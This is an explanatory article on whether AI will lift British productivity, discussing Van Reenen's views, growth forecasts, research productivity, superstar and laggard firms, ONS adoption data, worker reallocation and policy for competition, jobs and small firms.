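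The British government has lowered its expectations for AI. Its AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 said that AI could add £400 billion to the economy by 2030. In October 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament that this figure came from a 2023 report that Google had commissioned from the consultancy Public First (Stan, 2026, *UK AI growth figure of £400bn came from a Google report*). The government's own model gives a range of £55 billion to £140 billion in 2030, with a central estimate of £120 billion, or roughly 4% of the economy. Narayan called the estimates "hugely uncertain" and did not formally withdraw the £400 billion figure, which, like the model's estimates, is not Van Reenen's.

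| Forecast | Extra productivity growth a year (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu, US | Less than 0.1 |
| Executives in four countries (Yotzov and colleagues) | 0.5 |
| Aghion and Bunel, central estimate | 0.7 |
| American executives (Yotzov and colleagues) | 0.75 |
| UK government (Stan) | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| Needed to raise British growth from 1.0% to 2.5% | 1.5 |

The forecasts cover different periods and mix labour productivity with total factor productivity, so small differences between them mean little. But even the top of the government's range would leave Britain slightly short of the growth rate Van Reenen remembered from before the crisis.

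Some AI developers consider much larger effects. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) cites scenarios from the AI company Anthropic in which GDP grows by 2.4% to 15.4% a year, with 12% unemployment in the most extreme case. Growth of 15% would be far outside the experience of any rich country. Ordinary office use of AI seems unlikely to produce it, and AI would probably have to speed up invention itself.

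### Making research more productive

When firms use AI to do existing work more cheaply, productivity rises until they have all done so, then levels off. Using AI to make research more productive can keep growth higher for much longer, because it leads to more new ideas each year.

Van Reenen helped write the best-known paper on this subject. In *Are ideas getting harder to find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) start from a simple equation:

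*growth = research productivity × research effort*

Suppose a country's 1,000 researchers produce growth of 2% a year. If the country later employs 2,000 researchers and still grows by 2%, its research productivity, or growth per researcher, has halved.

In the paper's most striking example, doubling the number of components on a computer chip about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The economists found similar declines in research productivity almost everywhere they looked. For the American economy as a whole, according to the summary *Ideas are getting harder to find*, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while research productivity has fallen 41-fold, or by 5.1% a year. Together, these changes imply that growth has fallen to about 56% of its earlier rate (23 divided by 41). If research productivity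 keeps falling at that pace, the US has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate, according to Google's *Economic Opportunity*.

Van Reenen's explanation is that as knowledge accumulates, researchers have to specialise more narrowly to master it, and he told ZME Science that "it's very complicated to get all of these people and ideas together". In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, a summary for MIT, Van Reenen (2017) saw encouraging signs that the supply of ideas had not run out.

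Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* disputes the paper's interpretation. The national figures leave room for doubt because they measure ideas by the economic growth that follows. Research productivity would also appear to fall if ideas were as plentiful as ever but firms had become worse at using them. In that case, even many new ideas from AI wouldn't help much. The chip figures are harder to explain this way because they measure a technical achievement directly.

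AI could make researchers more productive by helping them search, analyse or design, and it could add to research effort by doing researchers' jobs. Doubling research productivity once would make up for about 13 years of decline. Adding AI researchers could do more, because a country can build computers much faster than it can train scientists.

Baily and colleagues see suggestive evidence that generative AI is an "invention in the method of invention", like the microscope. For instance, it can sharpen imperfect telescope images or simulate experiments that would otherwise need a laboratory. But Batten points out that computers also changed how people invent things. Research productivity kept falling throughout the computer age, so AI will have to help researchers much more than computers did.

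The results of 2026 suggest that AI might arrive faster than earlier technologies. AI solved several famous open problems in mathematics, which required new ideas, not just a faster search through old ones. But mathematics is unusually well suited to AI, since a computer can check a proof and nobody has to run an experiment. A new drug needs clinical trials, and a new battery needs a factory. If a drug took four years to discover and six to test, cutting discovery to a single day would still leave six years of testing, so researchers would finish projects only about 1.7 times as fast.

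Economists call such slow steps weak links. In slides for a February 2026 talk, *The Impact of AI on US Productivity*, Bloom (2026) set out two possible futures, one in which AI speeds up its own improvement and growth explodes, and another in which weak links hold it back. He warned that the two could be hard to tell apart for many years.

Van Reenen doesn't appear to have said publicly whether AI could reverse the decline he helped document. His 2023 forecast drew on how long earlier technologies took to raise productivity, and it would be a stretch to treat it as a prediction about AI scientists. Even so, a surge of discoveries in 2026 would be unlikely to raise British productivity much by 2028, because firms would first have to turn the discoveries into products, and other firms would have to learn to use them.

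## The gap between the most productive firms and the rest

Firms in the same industry differ widely in how much they produce per hour worked. Economists call the most productive ones frontier firms and those well behind them laggard firms. Van Reenen expects AI to favour companies that are already ahead. If he is right, AI will do much for national productivity only if other firms learn to use it or workers move to the leading firms (reallocation).

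### Why AI has to spread

Suppose frontier firms employ 20% of a country's workers and produce 200 units per worker per hour, while other firms produce 100. The national average is then 120.

| What changes | Frontier firms | Other firms | Workers at frontier firms | National average | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 100 | 20% | 120 | – |
| AI adds 10% at frontier firms only | 220 | 100 | 20% | 124 | 3.3% |
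| AI adds 10% everywhere | 220 | 110 | 20% | 132 | 10% |
| A further 10% of workers move to frontier firms, with no gain from AI | 200 | 100 | 30% | 130 | 8.3% |

Because frontier firms produce only a third of the output here, their productivity growth would have to rise by 4.5 percentage points a year to add the 1.5 points Britain needs if AI helped no other firms. Moving workers to frontier firms achieves nearly as much as a 10% gain in every firm, but only if they become as productive as their new colleagues and the frontier firms can sell 50% more.

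In *Why isn't digitalisation improving productivity growth?* (2023), Coyle writes that the top 5 or 10% of firms across rich countries have pulled further ahead of the average since the mid-2000s. In *The Evolution of Inequality in Productivity and Wages* (2010), Giulia Faggio, Kjell Salvanes and Van Reenen found that productivity differences between British firms had been widening since the early 1980s. They also found that most of the growth in British pay inequality came from differences between firms in the same industry.

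It is less clear that this gap caused the slowdown. *Diagnosing the UK productivity slowdown* (2022) finds that the fall in productivity growth after 2008 came mainly from within industries, and much less from workers moving between them. That leaves open whether most firms slowed down or the best firms in each industry stopped expanding. In 2020 Van Reenen told Nesta that he was still trying to work out whether technology was spreading more slowly to other firms because large firms were pulling away. He did think that Britain, which leads the world in few industries, should focus more on spreading existing technology than on inventing new technology.

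### AI and superstar firms

Superstar firms are very large, highly productive companies that take a growing share of their markets. Van Reenen told CEPR in 2023 that AI would probably strengthen them, mainly because they have so much data. Google uses information from each search to improve later ones, and a rival with few users can't collect the same information. He saw similar advantages in Amazon's recommendations and in personalised advertising. The largest firms can also hire the best AI specialists, and he expected some of those specialists, along with the firms' shareholders, to become very rich.

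This forecast builds on his research into the share of income that goes to workers. In *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (2020), David Autor, David Dorn, Lawrence Katz, Christina Patterson and Van Reenen found that workers' share had fallen most in the American industries where a few firms had gained the most market share. It fell mainly because sales moved to firms that already paid out relatively little of their income in wages. Workers' share at the typical firm had not fallen much.

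For example, if two firms are the same size and one pays 70% of its income to workers while the other pays 50%, workers get 60% overall. If the second firm grows to 70% of the market, workers' overall share falls to 56%, even though neither firm has changed the share it pays. If productivity rose by 10% over the same period, average pay would rise by less than 3%. AI could therefore end the productivity slowdown through superstar firms and still disappoint most workers.

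Superstar firms are not necessarily bad for productivity. When a highly productive firm expands, it moves the economy towards the last row of the table. But a dominant firm may stop competing on merit and start keeping rivals out. Coyle notes that some researchers blame growing market power for part of the weakness in productivity.

Van Reenen also acknowledged a case against his forecast, which is that other firms can copy or rent AI software. He agreed that services such as Amazon's rented computing make it easier to start a business. The case is stronger now than it was in 2023 because several developers publish capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

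Earlier technologies offer some support for this more hopeful view. The Behavioural Insights Team's *The impact of technology diffusions on growth and productivity* (2025), a review for the British government, describes research on cloud computing by DeStefano, Kneller and Timmis. Using records of all UK firms, they found that cloud computing increased sales and jobs more at young firms than at established ones, because the young firms no longer had to buy their own equipment. But they also found that fast broadband helped small British firms to grow without raising their output per worker.

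The data argument applies best to companies that build AI or digital services, since a plumber doesn't need Google's data to use a chatbot. But large banks and retailers hold customer records that no rented model contains, and many have built their own software around them. Coyle cites the economist James Bessen, who argues that dominant firms in many industries use such software to outcompete rivals. She suggested that AI models might eventually make this expertise routine, as happened in the early cotton industry, where new machines at first required scarce skills. Open-weight models have probably weakened the superstars' hold on AI itself, but they do less to reduce the advantages in data and management that determine how well a firm uses it.

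### Inexperienced workers and laggard firms

In several experiments, AI has helped less experienced workers most. The Productivity Institute's *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay* (2026) cites a study in which customer-support staff with an AI assistant resolved 14% more queries an hour, with the largest gains among the newest staff. AI might also help weaker firms most, but the study couldn't show whether they would catch up, because all the staff worked for the same large company.

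An invented example shows how AI can narrow the gap between workers within a firm while widening the gap between firms. At a frontier firm, experienced staff resolve 12 queries an hour and novices 8, an average of 10 if there are equal numbers of each. At a laggard firm, the figures are 6 and 4, an average of 5. The frontier firm adopts an AI tool that makes its novices 30% faster but does not help its experienced staff. Its novices now resolve 10.4 queries an hour, close to their experienced colleagues' 12. This raises the firm's average to 11.2, making it 2.24 times as productive as the laggard instead of twice.

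If the laggard adopted the tool with the same results, the ratio would only return to two. The laggard would catch up if it employed more novices or learned more from the tool. But its problem may be old equipment, poor management or a product few people want.

Speeding up individual workers doesn't always speed up the firm. The Productivity Institute reports that software developers using AI write more than three times as much code but release only 30% more software, because people still have to check, test and launch it. A firm that was already slow at those steps would presumably gain even less.

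### Which British firms use AI

In June 2026, the ONS found that 49% of British businesses with at least 250 employees used some form of AI, compared with 28% of those with fewer than ten. Coyle and colleagues presented 2025 figures from the same survey at a conference, showing that the share using AI increased steadily with firm size, from 24% of the smallest firms to 36% of those with 50 to 99 employees and 44% of the largest. The shares for the smallest and largest firms have each risen by about four or five points since then, so the gap has barely changed.

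Small firms that use AI seem to use it more intensively. Of the firms using AI, 17% of the smallest told the ONS that they used it extensively, against 9% of the largest. Multiplying these figures by the adoption rates suggests that extensive users are 4% to 5% of all firms in both groups. The comparison is biased towards small firms, because two people can quickly transform a two-person business, and managers of large firms were often unsure how much their staff used AI. Even so, large firms' lead is smaller than the gap in adoption rates implies.

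Other surveys find much higher AI use among small firms. IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026) reports that 54% of firms in a British Chambers of Commerce survey used AI, and about 94% of the sample were small or medium-sized. Firms that answer a business group's survey about AI are probably keener on it than most, so the ONS figures are a better guide to the whole economy.

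Size is also a poor stand-in for productivity, because a ten-person software company may produce far more per hour worked than a supermarket chain. In *What does firm-level data tell us about AI adoption in the UK?*, Poquiz and Nguyen (2026) compared British firms with at least ten employees in 2023 and found that AI users and non-users were about equally productive. They concluded that AI might be widening the gap between large and small firms, but not between productive and unproductive ones.

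That conclusion may already be out of date. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives in four countries more than two years later and found that AI use was higher at more productive firms and at younger ones. The results may differ partly because the surveys cover different firms, and productive firms may also have adopted AI faster since 2023. It is less likely that AI made its users more productive, since most of the executives saw no effect on their firm's productivity. The higher use among younger firms fits the research on cloud computing and is weak evidence against the idea that established superstar firms will take all the gains.

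### Moving workers to better firms

Britain has not been good at moving workers to its most productive firms. For *The power of one* (2025), the McKinsey Global Institute studied 8,300 large firms in retail, vehicles and aerospace, travel and logistics, and computers and electronics. It split their annual productivity growth between 2011 and 2019 into two parts:

| Percentage points a year | US | Germany | UK |
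|---|---|---|---|
| Changes within firms | 1.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Reallocation between firms | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Total | 2.1 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

In *AI and productivity*, the economist Tera Allas repeats the American figures and suggests that weak reallocation may limit Britain's gains from AI. The original study only partly supports this. Reallocation accounts for 0.7 points, or a third, of the gap between the American and British samples. The rest arose because American firms became more productive and British ones did not. The four sectors also leave out finance and most professional services, where Britain is strong and where much AI use takes place.

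The study is also evidence against the idea that growth depends on laggards catching up. Laggards closed the gap in four of nine sectors with rapid productivity growth, while leaders pulled further ahead in the other five. Fewer than 100 firms produced about two thirds of the gains. This is partly because only a very large firm can move a national average by itself. Small firms outside the sample still contributed up to 30% of productivity growth in these sectors. But the results suggest that a government could do as much good by letting strong firms expand as by helping weak ones improve.

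In its outlook for 2026, the Resolution Foundation reported that closing firms in Britain accounted for the highest share of job losses since 2011, according to Credit Connect's *2026 could be a turning point for productivity*. The foundation thought higher interest rates, energy prices and minimum wages were driving "zombie" firms, which had survived the 2010s despite low productivity, out of business. By August, however, the foundation's *Forget the hype and gloom* attributed the productivity recovery to the same workers doing the same jobs in the same sectors. Workers may still have moved from weaker to stronger firms within a sector, but there is little sign of the larger upheaval the foundation had expected.

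Closing weak firms helps the country only if their workers find better jobs. Suppose that, in the first example, laggard firms shed a tenth of the country's workers. If they move to frontier firms, national output rises by 8.3%. If they stay unemployed, total output falls by 8.3%, even though output per worker rises by 1.9% because the average no longer includes some of the least productive jobs.

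### Competition, jobs and taxes

Van Reenen's policies are meant to keep markets open and help workers to move. He told Nesta that governments should not break up companies just for being big, because the hope of growing encourages firms to innovate. He objected to dominant firms using their power to keep others out, citing Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp while both were small. He said regulators too often had to prove that a target would become a serious competitor, which nobody can know in advance. He wanted the buyer to show instead that there was no significant risk of that happening. He would break up companies only as a last resort. He was talking about mergers in general, but the same rule could apply when a large AI company buys a promising start-up.

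Van Reenen told CEPR that he was not worried about mass unemployment, because new technologies have always destroyed some jobs and created others. He expected routine coding to come under pressure and companies to remove some layers of management, while the people who remained would do more varied work and make more of the decisions. Overall job losses have been small so far. Among British businesses using AI to improve their operations, the ONS found that AI had led 6% to cut staff and 1% to add staff, while 63% reported no change.

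The historical argument is weaker for AI that can do almost any kind of mental work, since people may have fewer new tasks to move into. Van Reenen allowed for this when he said that the remaining jobs would be interesting "at least until the AGI comes on" (artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's). In 2023 he guessed that AGI was still some way off. The capable AI agents of 2026 make that guess less safe.

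Van Reenen's model for helping workers who lose out is Denmark's "flexicurity", under which employers can dismiss people fairly easily while the state supports and retrains them. He accepted that retraining wouldn't help everyone, particularly people in their fifties like himself, and wanted the tax and benefit system to compensate those it didn't help. Without these measures, he expected a political reaction against change in general. When Phillips objected that most countries had weakened such protections over the previous 30 years, Van Reenen pointed to Germany, where apprenticeships and strong unions had helped to spread the gains from technology. Germany's example shows that the model can work outside Scandinavia, but Britain would need many years to build similar institutions.

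Van Reenen opposed AI taxes because a company or country that holds back will lose business to others that don't. This is a good argument against taxing the use of AI, which would slow the adoption Britain needs. It is less persuasive against taxing the profits of very successful AI companies, since such a tax need not discourage a small firm from using a chatbot. His compensation scheme would also need money, and if superstar firms keep reducing the share of income that goes to wages, governments may have to raise more of it from profits.

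### Help for small firms

Britain has already tried to help small firms adopt technology, with poor results. The Behavioural Insights Team reports that Help to Grow: Digital, which gave small firms a discount on software, closed after reaching only 1% of its planned take-up. By September 2023, 5,290 people had completed Help to Grow: Management, a subsidised training course. Britain has more than a million small employers, so fewer than one in 200 could have had a manager who completed the course.

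The software discount may have addressed the wrong problem. In the ONS survey, between 7% and 14% of firms, depending on their size, said that cost had prevented or delayed their use of AI. Lack of expertise was one of the most common barriers, reaching 18% among firms with 100 to 249 employees. But 41% of firms with at least ten employees reported no barrier. A firm that sees no barrier and still doesn't use AI may not know what to do with it, in which case cheaper software won't help.

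Training is more promising if firms take part. The Behavioural Insights Team cites Giorcelli (2019), who found that a management training programme in Italy raised long-run productivity by helping managers use advanced machinery better. To attract more firms, the team recommends promoting schemes locally and letting managers learn from their peers. Van Reenen told Nesta that governments rarely evaluate their support for businesses properly. He would try many versions of that support, measure the results, and expand only those that worked.
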